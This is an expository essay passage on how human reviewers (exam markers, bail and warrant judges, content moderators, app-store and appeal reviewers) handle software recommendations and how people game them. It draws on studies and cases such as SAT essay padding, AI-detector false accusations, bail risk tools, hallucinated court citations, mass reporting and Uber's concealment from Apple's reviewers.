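### Candidates who write for the examiner

Length is easier for a candidate to control. Massey found that A-level English literature scripts with longer answers and more quotations tended to receive higher marks. But candidates who know more also have more to write, so we can't tell from this whether padding raises marks.

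The best-known evidence on essay length comes from the SAT, an American college admissions test that introduced a 25-minute essay in 2005. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, examined the graded sample essays that the College Board, which runs the test, had published. He told the New York Times that year that anyone who scored them by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. The shortest, about 100 words, had the lowest score, and the longest, about 400, had the highest. He also noticed that essays with factual errors could still score highly.

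The College Board had picked these essays to illustrate each score, so they probably fitted the pattern better than ordinary essays would. A student with nothing to say may also struggle to fill the page in 25 minutes. The figure shows that length predicted the score very well in these samples, but not that an extra hundred empty words would have raised it.

Perelman later came closer to testing whether students could game the marking. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2014 that he had coached 16 students who were retaking the SAT after mediocre essay scores. He told them to include plenty of detail, whether or not it was true, impressive words such as "plethora", and a few memorised quotations, even if they were irrelevant. By his account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile.

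This result is striking, and the study involved real examiners and people with something to gain, which most experiments on reviewers lack. But no comparable group retook the test without coaching. Students with unusually low scores tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, and some of these students may have learned to organise an essay better. Ordinary improvement could explain part of the jump, but it is unlikely to explain such a large one in almost every student. Nobody independently judged whether the second essays were better than the first.

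A stronger study would randomly assign students to this coaching or to ordinary writing lessons, then have one group of examiners mark the essays at normal speed and another mark them with time to check the facts and discuss the argument. If coaching raised only the marks given at normal speed, it would have taught students to game the examiner. A cheaper study would add padding to existing essays and compare the marks, as the handwriting experiments did with neatness. For now, the evidence that appearance can raise a mark without any change in quality is much better for handwriting than for formulas or padding.

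Examiners also learn to recognise formulas. At one meeting Elliott observed, examiners associated a "checklist approach" with weaker work. Trainers warned examiners about candidates who use signposting phrases to make an essay seem better organised than it is. A formula may therefore help a weak candidate reach the middle of the range but hold back a stronger one who relies on it.

Not all advice about pleasing examiners is gaming. Morin and colleagues suggest encouraging candidates to use short sentences and a logical structure, because examiners disagree less about answers they can follow. Following that advice helps the examiner see what a candidate knows, whereas Perelman's students were trying to hide gaps in their knowledge.

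### When software and a person both mark

Some systems combine an engine's score with a human's and use disagreement to decide which essays need another look. Suppose both score an essay from 0 to 6, and the rules allow a difference of one point. If the human gives 5 and the engine gives 4, the essay gets no further review. If the engine gives 2 instead, a second human reads the essay and the engine's score no longer counts.

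Rereading an essay when the examiner's and the engine's marks disagree catches a mistake that only one of them makes. If a padded essay deserves a 3 but the examiner and the engine both reward length and give it a 5, the marks agree and nobody reads it again. Shared mistakes are likely when developers train an engine to predict human marks, because the engine learns the examiners' shortcuts along with their standards. A candidate who knows those shortcuts can raise both marks and avoid the second reading.

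The arrangement also requires a human score to compare with the engine's. In the Massachusetts error of 2025, the gap between the engine's zero and the administrator's six would have triggered a second reading under almost any rule, but most essays in the lower grades had only the engine's score.

Seeing the earlier marks also affects how a second reader marks. In the Ofqual study, each examiner marked 50 scripts with no marks or notes on them and reviewed 50 others with the original marks and notes visible. Reviewers usually kept the original mark, even on answers where examiners who could not see it consistently gave higher or lower ones. Reviewers' marks also varied less. Some of this was due to following instructions rather than anchoring, because reviewers were told to change a mark only if it was wrong, not merely because they would have given a different one.

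That instruction makes sense for appeals, where two examiners can reasonably differ by a mark. It is riskier when the first mark comes from software, because a reviewer who finds no reason to change any single mark may leave a consistent fault in place. An engine that marks every unusual essay one point too low might never produce a mark that looks plainly wrong, so the reviewers' agreement would be poor evidence of its accuracy. The Greek teachers, who had no such instruction, also left much of the error in the proposed marks.

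### Accusations that begin with software

Universities have used software in a similar way to look for misconduct. An AI detector estimates the likelihood that a program wrote an essay, and a member of staff decides whether to pursue the case. Unlike a proposed mark, the estimate is hard to check against the essay, because honest students can write in the style the detector associates with AI.

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. A detector that flags 80% of the AI essays and 2% of the honest ones will produce 400 correct flags and 190 false ones, so nearly a third of the flagged students are innocent. A reviewer who considers only the 2% error rate, and not how many essays are honest, will trust each flag far too much.

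ABC News in Australia reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which concerned AI. Some students described having to prove their innocence with notes and search histories. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and applied for jobs while her academic record showed her results as withheld. The university said the total was substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

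The share of dismissed cases does not measure the detector's error rate, because some referrals had other evidence behind them and a student who could not prove their innocence may still have been innocent. The dismissals do show that reviewers did not approve every referral. But a review that takes months can harm a student even when the decision is right.

Dishonest students can also game detectors. A student with access to a similar tool can reword an AI-written essay until the warning disappears, and if staff investigate only flagged work, nobody will then question it. An honest student who never thinks to test an essay is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a careful cheat is to be correctly flagged. Counting accusations cannot show how often students evade detection this way, because those who succeed are not accused.

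## What field trials and court records show about judges

Researchers can test bail decisions more firmly than exam marks, which they can only compare with other examiners' marks. When a judge releases someone before trial, court records later show whether that person returned to court and whether the police arrested them again. In many American courts, software estimates each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested and recommends a decision, which a judge has a few minutes to accept or reject.

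### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a randomly chosen half. They call their interim results, which cover 1,891 first arrests, an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis.

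The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. The agreement in the other 70% overstates the PSA's influence, because the judge would often have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

The records don't directly show whether those extra agreements were improvements, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done after an unconditional release. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because about the same share of defendants in each half of the trial would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that share, which nobody knows, is 750 of every 1,000. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the PSA and 580 with it, needless cash bail has risen by 20 cases, whatever the true total.

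By this method, the PSA made no significant difference to needless cash bail, to releases followed by a new crime, or to the two errors combined. The judge who saw it was also no better at choosing when to override it.

The researchers could only estimate a range for how the PSA would have performed alone, because it never decided a case. Even so, following it every time would have led to needless cash bail clearly more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly preventing more crime. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model given the same facts, was also too harsh. The judge did better than the PSA if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower values the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the PSA at any value the researchers tried.

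This judge did not simply accept the software's recommendations, but the trial provides no evidence that the judge made better decisions with the software than without it. One possible reason is that the PSA relies mostly on criminal records, which a judge can also consult. The trial covers only one county and one tool, and its measure of a correct decision does not account for whether cash bail itself changes people's behavior.

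### When a recommendation offers cover

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see whether software rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, a new policy also recommended that they not set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate, but it didn't change how the software estimated risk. High-risk cases received no such recommendation, so they show what would probably have happened without it.

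Compared with the high-risk cases, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the low and moderate groups. Some of that rise may have had another cause, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using the ratings, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any jump in bail decisions there must have come from the rating. She concluded that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases where they had not, she estimated that the recommendation raised decisions without money bail by 30–40% in marginal cases, those close to the cut-off for high risk. If judges had previously set no money bail in 40 of 100 such cases, that increase would bring the number to between 52 and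 56.

A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The rating gave judges no new information about them, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

The recommendation was based on a rating the judges could already see, so it added no information about the defendant. Albright therefore argues that it changed the judges' incentives. If a recommended release goes wrong, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation, as in the blame model.

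The explanation fits the results, but Albright infers the change in blame rather than measuring it. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought it expressed what the state wanted. The Dane County results also fit the liability theory poorly. A judge is most exposed to blame after releasing someone against a recommendation of cash bail if that person then commits a crime, yet the Dane County judge regularly released people against such recommendations. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether recommendations have more effect on judges who are about to face an election.

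If Albright is right, whoever writes the recommendations can change what judges do without improving the predictions or persuading anyone that defendants are safer. Kentucky did this openly, to encourage leniency. A recommendation to detain could give judges the same cover for detaining defendants.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

A human reviewer is useful only if their overrides are better than the recommendations they replace. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges often overrode a risk tool's advice to release or detain defendants.

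The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not look less accurate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. The tool could also release 80, choosing those it rates safest. If only 14 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides did harm. The tool's 80 will include some people the judge detained, and nobody observed how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges released.

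The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have found its best judges by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case where someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and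 money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool, but the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues had the tool release as many people as the judge did, so they tested how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail too often. A tool can rank defendants well but set the threshold in the wrong place, and a judge can correct the threshold despite ranking defendants badly. The tools and courts also differed.

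### Large effects and small ones

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. They synthesized selected studies rather than searching systematically, and nearly all the evidence comes from the United States. One meta-analysis they cite found reductions in imprisonment across 22 studies, but its authors rated more than half of those studies at serious risk of bias.

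Albright's large effect can still be real, because she measured whether decisions changed, while the main result from Dane County concerns whether they became more accurate. If a recommendation leads judges to release ten more people and five of them commit crimes, the lives of all ten change but the number of mistakes stays the same.

A state policy also backed Kentucky's recommendations, and the effect of such recommendations can fade. Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell as official support weakened. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia also declined over time. A study of the first two years may therefore find a much larger effect than a study of the first ten.

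Judges may also have been following prosecutors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Where judges still do this, a risk score could have little effect because they are following the prosecutor instead. A small effect from the software would then be poor evidence that they decide independently.

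The finding that judges do not over-rely on the tools rests largely on how often they override them, which is also weak evidence. A better test would be how judges respond to wrong advice, and Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that comes close. They used mistakes people had made in calculating the recommended sentence under official guidelines, and found that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave. The errors weren't planted and no AI was involved, but judges partly followed wrong numbers in real cases, as legal professionals did with dice rolls in the laboratory.

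### Citing the score when it helps

Judges can also decide first and mention the score afterwards. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts. People who worked in these courts said hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly five minutes.

Esthappan found that the judges used risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. This helped them manage competing pressures. They had too many cases for their resources, were legally required to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and faced public scrutiny. A score gave them an apparently objective reason for a decision that people were likely to criticise.

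This makes court transcripts hard to interpret. If a judge cites a high score when detaining one person and doesn't mention a low score when detaining the next, the software will appear from the transcripts to drive detention. Researchers would need the scores from every hearing, even those where nobody mentioned them, to detect this selective citing. Interviews can show that judges use scores this way, but not how often, and judges may not describe their reasons accurately.

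Court staff can manipulate the score. Esthappan cites earlier research in which officers adjusted the criteria they entered until the tool's result matched their own opinion. A judge who reviews only the score would be reviewing the officer's opinion without knowing it.

### Three minutes for a warrant

Search warrants are an example of review in which approval is the normal result. To search a place in the United States, police generally need a judge to agree that they have probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to expect evidence of a crime there. In Utah, an officer fills in an electronic template and the judge on call receives an alert. The software delivers a queue of proposed decisions to the judge, who must approve or reject each one, but it does not decide whether a search is justified.

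De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 warrant submissions from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those withdrawn. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. These times run from when the judge opened the application to the decision, so they usually overstate the time spent reading.

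The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the approved applications. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. That application ran to nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it, compared with roughly 240 for an ordinary adult. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone". The warrant named neither an owner nor a place, so taken literally it allowed police to seize anyone's rose gold iPhone.

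Judges took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve a warrant application and 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny one, even though they can deny an application as soon as they find a required element missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues see the gap as a sign that judges open an application expecting to approve it. The system may also contribute by making disagreement more work, as in the model of effort, because a judge who denies an application has to give a reason, while most of an approved warrant is already filled in.

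The Utah courts reject the study's conclusions. The judiciary says it told the researchers about inaccurate data and flawed methods almost a year before publication, and that they chose not to make the corrections it suggested. By the judiciary's own figures, the average review takes about 12 minutes (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026).

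The median is a better guide than the average to the length of a typical warrant review, because an application left open over lunch adds an hour to the total but no extra scrutiny. If a judge reviews nine warrants in three minutes each and leaves a tenth open for 93 minutes, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The study's average was nearly 23 minutes, but it fell to about nine when the researchers removed 17 extreme cases.

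The broadcaster's report does not specify which data the judiciary considers wrong. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss one possible fault. Some judges said the system had logged them out during a review, which could have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that their data would probably not reveal it.

### Could nearly all the applications be sound?

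A court could have a 98% approval rate because officers bring 98 sound applications out of 100 and the judge rejects the two bad ones. It could also have that rate if officers bring only 80 sound applications out of 100 and the judge rejects just two of the 20 bad ones.

Most of Utah's applications were probably sound. Probable cause is a low standard, which judges in one survey equated, on average, with about 50% certainty. Officers gain little by submitting an application that a judge will reject, and in some districts prosecutors often check applications first. The rise from 93% to 98% may mean that review worked, if officers fixed the faults that judges had found.

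The short review times are also less alarming for some applications than for others. Among those approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, more than a third were almost identical to another application. The median length was 1,008 words, but only 438 described the facts of the case. The rest included standard wording and the officer's qualifications. A judge who went straight to the facts and skimmed them at 650 words a minute would need 40 seconds. That is enough time to notice a missing suspect, though perhaps not a weak link between the suspect and the place to be searched.

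The differences between judges are harder to explain by saying that the applications were sound. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application and others approved less than 80%. Judges work in shifts, so some may have received harder cases, but a gap this large suggests that some judges approved applications that others would have refused.

De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications. They had expected most to be justified. Several were too vague, too broad or poorly supported. They could not review denied applications, because the state does not keep them. A court could settle much of the argument by keeping every application and having a second judge, who does not know the first decision, review a random sample without time pressure.

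Judges have little chance to learn from their mistakes because they are unlikely to hear whether a search found what the police expected, according to the researchers. Defendants can later ask a court to exclude the evidence, but in an older study of 7,500 cases, they succeeded in fewer than 1%.

### The parole judges and their lunch

Court records can also make judges look worse than they are. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. Many people concluded that judges deny more requests when they are hungry or tired.

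That conclusion requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard asked people who worked in the system and learned that the two were related. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had a lawyer. If six prisoners with lawyers come before three without, the success rate will fall during the session even if the judges' attention never changes.

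Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. In 2016, Glöckner showed that much of the decline could result from how the judges managed their time. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short cases at the end of a session, and those are more often rejections.

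Tired judges may still decide differently, but the parole study's records cannot show this because the people running the hearings arranged the order of cases. A prisoner's lawyer who fought for the first slot after lunch because of that study might gain nothing. The study of Canvas grades had a better safeguard because some graders worked through the alphabet backwards, and the disadvantage shifted to students whose names came early in the alphabet.

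### Choosing the judge

Several Utah police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they knew which judges to avoid, and that they had often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. The researchers also report strong signs of this in the timing of applications around shift changes, but have left the full analysis for later work.

This gaming by timing is some of the clearest evidence that people exploit differences between reviewers. The officers knew the judges' habits, had something to gain and acted on what they knew. It is less clear what they gained, since nearly every application is eventually approved. A lenient judge may save them a rewrite or approve a broader search. Officers might also prefer a judge who answers quickly, even if they don't want a careless one.

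The practice also distorts comparisons between judges. If officers save their weakest applications for lenient judges, the gap in approval rates between lenient and strict judges would understate the real difference in leniency.

Police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in 2020 during a search of her home. De Figueiredo and colleagues write that officers had lied to obtain the warrant, and cite a report that the judge signed five warrants in 12 minutes. More time would have helped the judge notice thin evidence, but it might not have exposed a plausible lie. To expose one, the judge would have had to question the officer or check a claim with somebody else.

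### Orders that the winning side wrote

In many American courts, a judge who has decided a dispute asks the winning side's lawyer to draft the order. The judge then reviews a document written by someone with an interest in its contents, and the easiest option is to sign it unchanged.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. On appeal, that lawyer defended it with more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that AI had produced the false cases. It threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

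The husband's side benefited because the judge was willing to sign its lawyer's draft, but that does not prove the lawyer meant to exploit that willingness. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot would have produced the same draft. If that happened, two human reviewers in a row, the lawyer and the judge, passed a machine's error without looking up the citations.

Judges' own staff can introduce AI errors into rulings without any involvement by the parties. In 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious mistakes, and later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to help draft them. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

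A California case the same year, *Lacey v. State Farm*, came closer to showing that false citations can persuade a judge. A federal court had appointed a retired judge to manage part of the dispute, and he read a brief containing false citations and found its authorities persuasive. He looked them up to learn more, discovered that some did not exist, and wrote that the false ones had almost ended up in a judicial order. He ordered the law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

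Looking up a case takes a minute or two, so invented citations are among the easier errors for a judge to catch, and the losing side has good reason to look for them. The woman in Georgia appealed, but the target of a search warrant usually learns of the application only after a judge has approved it.

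## What platform records and interviews show about content reviewers

People who review posts for social media companies often have less than 20 seconds per case, compared with the three minutes or so that Utah's judges took over a typical warrant. Anyone with an account can send them a case. Most of the evidence about reviewers' work comes from interviews, company reports and the results of appeals, because platforms rarely let outsiders check a random sample of decisions.

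### From flag to appeal

A post usually reaches a reviewer because software flagged it or another user reported it. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) notes that platforms let software act on some violations without human review. Reviewers handle much of the rest. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that these are often the most complex and distressing cases.

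*Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) describes how users who report a post have to label it with a violation from the platform's list, such as hate speech or spam. A moderator or a bot then checks the post. If it breaks the rules, the platform can remove it, make it less visible or suspend the account.

A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, also lets users there take the dispute to an independent body.

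One video from Pakistan went through nearly all of these stages. In 2023 a politician gave a speech in parliament calling for public officials, including himself, to be hanged, and a news outlet posted it on Facebook. Software belonging to Meta, Facebook's owner, flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two people then reviewed it, and one thought it broke the rules while the other did not. Meta's specialists decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review difficult decisions, agreed in 2024. The 45 flags were much weaker evidence than 45 separate opinions because they all came from one company's software and concerned the same video.

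### Twenty seconds a post

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). The moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each (University of Queensland, *Judgement call*, 2025). The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so moderators often had to judge jokes and insults from countries they did not live in. They also had to be at least 95% accurate, the researchers wrote in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025, republished by Glasswings).

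These targets leave little time for checking. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 seconds to confirm what a flag suggests and 60 seconds to examine a post properly. Confirming all 1,500 flags would take 15,000 of the shift's 28,800 seconds. If the reviewer never took a break, the remaining 13,800 seconds would be enough to spend the extra 50 seconds on 276 posts, or 18% of them.

The 95% accuracy target does not necessarily encourage more checking. If the flags are right 95% of the time, a reviewer who follows every one meets the target without reading any posts. If the flags are right only 90% of the time, the reviewer has to find half of the wrong ones, and will do best by looking for mistakes that are quick to spot. An auditor who sees the same flag may make the same mistake as the reviewer and count the decision as correct.

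The interviews suggest that moderators respond to time pressure by avoiding difficult judgments. Chatterjee, who watched some of them work through screen sharing, told the university that they chose posts they could assess quickly and left complex ones waiting. They were also more likely to let automated tools remove flagged words or phrases than to assess the content themselves.

On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to choose removal, the harsher penalty, whatever the software had suggested. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, by contrast, extra work made people more reluctant to reject the machine's suggestion. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend that platforms standardise the steps so that moderators don't choose a penalty to save time.

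Sixteen interviews can't show how many mistakes these habits cause, and nobody tested the moderators by adding posts with known right answers to their queues. The time pressure is well documented. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India, also describes decisions made within a few seconds. Blackwell, drawing on earlier research, gives a lower workload of hundreds of posts a day, so 1,500 may not be typical everywhere.

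Someone who knew these habits could hide abuse in the middle of a long video, where a reviewer would need several minutes to find it. There is better evidence that people game the software than that they game reviewers in this way. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, Thomas Hughes, chief executive of the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe, described users who replace letters in slurs with symbols or mix alphabets to get past filters. A post that gets past the filters reaches a human reviewer only if someone reports it.

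### Reporting someone until a post comes down

Mass reporting is an organised effort to report someone's posts, often with automated tools, so that the platform removes them or bans the account. *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) draws on interviews with social media creators who had experienced it. The attacks left them with few sources of help and restricted their access to the platform's own support.

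Other groups have used the same tactic. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on the Chinese platform Weibo in which fans of celebrities publicly coordinated reports of posts that criticised those celebrities. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government, sometimes with thousands of complaints against one person. Some members made their own accounts resemble the target's and then reported the target for impersonation, so a reviewer who compared the two accounts would have found a real resemblance.

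In 2022 Meta removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for hate speech, bullying and using fake identities. The people running them had coordinated in a Facebook group that appeared to be about cooking.

These cases show that people try to exploit reporting systems, but not how often they fool human reviewers. Meta's reports describe the complaints but don't give the number that led to removals. Creators can see that a post is gone, but usually can't tell whether a person approved the removal. TikTok has answered complaints about mass reporting by saying that people review the reports.

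Whether TikTok's answer is reassuring depends on how reports lead to a removal. If software automatically hides a post after enough reports, the attackers have gamed the software, and a human reviewer could have stopped them. But if every report leads to a review, human reviewers may help the attackers. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly removes a post that breaks no rules 2% of the time. If 50 reports produce 50 independent reviews and one decision to remove is enough, the post has a 64% chance of being removed (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The true figure would be lower because real reviewers follow the same rules and would tend to agree.

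A platform can prevent this by combining all reports about a post into one review. That does not help a creator whose attackers report 200 different videos once each. At the same 2% error rate, reviewers would wrongly remove four of them on average, and on many platforms a few violations are enough to suspend an account.

The number of reports could also anchor reviewers' judgments if they see it. None of these sources tested this, but a platform could test it by showing the number to only a random half of its reviewers.

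The DSA requires platforms to tell users in the EU whether they used automated means to reach a decision, which makes it easier to separate automatic removals from human ones. A researcher could collect these notices from creators who had been mass-reported and count how many removals involved a person.

Sincere reports can also skew what reviewers see. Quint et al. (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported content through REspect!, a German organisation that passes on reports of possibly illegal posts, and compared them with 1,353 people from the wider population. The reporters were older, more often men, more highly educated and markedly more left-wing. They also cared more about protecting people from harm, relative to free speech. Most said they acted out of civic duty or concern for others, but reviewers who rely on such reports will still see more posts that offend this group and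 fewer that offend other people. The portal came under attack during the study, and the researchers removed 156 fake responses from their own survey.

### False copyright notices

A copyright notice can be more effective than an ordinary report at getting a post removed because the law gives platforms a strong reason to comply. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform that doesn't promptly remove material after receiving a valid notice risks losing its immunity from damages for its users' infringement. Removing a lawful post usually has little consequence for the platform.

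As in the model of blame, a reviewer in this position will accept some notices that are probably wrong. Someone sending a false notice therefore only has to leave the reviewer in some doubt, not convince them that the claim is true.

The person whose post was removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. That delay may be long enough for a false claimant to keep a bad review offline during a product launch. A counter-notice must also include the sender's name and address, which may deter anonymous critics.

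*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. In about 4% of requests, the targeted page plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. About 28% had at least one feature that raised doubts about their validity. Automated systems sent most of these requests, so many of the faults were probably software errors rather than attempts to mislead.

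YouTube's measured error rate for copyright claims depends heavily on which claims are counted. In the first half of 2021, rights holders made more than 700 million claims through Content ID, software that compares uploaded videos with copyrighted material. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims and won 60% of those disputes, which overturned about 2.2 million claims, or 0.3% of the total. The true error rate is probably higher than 0.3%, because many people never dispute a wrong claim, and far below 60%, because people mostly dispute claims they think are wrong. Some uploaders won only because the claimant didn't reply in time. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines how YouTube creators also object informally, by publicly calling out claims they consider unfair.

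Court cases provide better evidence of intent. In 2013 a student journalist, Oliver Hotham, published answers that a group called Straight Pride UK had sent him. The answers embarrassed the group, which gave its press officer, Nick Steiner, a reason to want them removed. He sent a notice claiming copyright in them, and the company that runs WordPress.com took the article down. The company and Hotham sued him, and in 2015 an American court awarded them about $25,000 after he failed to respond to the case.

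People can also make money from false notices. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, alleging that he had filed dozens of false notices against people who made videos about the game Minecraft and had demanded payment from some of them. YouTube can close an account after three valid notices, so two false ones made the threat of a third convincing. Brady settled for $25,000 and apologised. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used false notices to remove more than 117,000 web addresses, including their competitors'.

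These lawsuits show that people deliberately exploit the notice system, but not how carefully anyone reviewed the notices. Platforms accept many notices automatically, and in those cases the sender has gamed the procedure rather than a person's judgement. The lawsuits also provide little evidence of how common the practice is, because suing makes sense only when someone can identify the sender.

### A version made for the reviewer

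Some companies show reviewers something different from what users get. Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times in 2017 that Uber had done this to Apple, which reviews iPhone apps before allowing them into its store. Uber's app could identify an iPhone even after the owner had deleted the app or erased the phone, which broke Apple's privacy rules. Uber used this to catch drivers in China who were creating fake accounts to collect bonuses. Its engineers drew a digital boundary around Apple's headquarters in California and had the app conceal the identification code from anyone inside.

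Apple employees working elsewhere discovered the trick. In early 2015 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, to stop or lose access to the store. Uber complied, and later said it used such methods to prevent fraud and did not track individual users after they deleted the app.

This is a clear case of gaming, because Uber had something to gain, knew where the reviewers worked and changed what they saw. More time or better training might not have helped a reviewer at headquarters, since everything on the screen could have looked acceptable. Uber could hide the problem, like the cheat in the inspection model who knows which cases the reviewer will check.

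A developer can also wait until after the review to turn on a prohibited feature. In August 2020 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, got Apple's approval for an update containing a hidden payment option that avoided Apple's commission, then switched the option on. Epic was openly challenging Apple's rules and expected a dispute. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that Epic had broken its contract with Apple.

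Advertisers use a similar method called cloaking. Their software sends visitors who seem to come from the platform's review team to a harmless page and shows everyone else the real one. In 2020, Facebook sued Basant Gajjar, the alleged operator of a cloaking service, and said his customers had used it to promote fake coronavirus cures and investment scams. Facebook reviews many advertisements automatically, so some of this cloaking was probably aimed at software rather than people.

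A platform can make these methods less reliable by reopening approved apps and advertisements at random times from ordinary phones and home internet connections. This would make it harder for senders to tell a reviewer from a customer.

### What overturned appeals measure

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the most recent figures on appeals. The Dublin-based centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where it could see the content, it overturned 74% of the platforms' decisions, up from 59% in its previous report.

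The centre can overturn 74% of the decisions it reviews even if platforms get most of their decisions right. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 5% of them are wrong. If people appeal one in 50 of the wrong decisions and one in 2,500 of the right ones, the centre will receive 1,000 justified appeals and 380 unjustified ones. It will overturn 72% of the decisions it reviews, although the platform was right 95% of the time.

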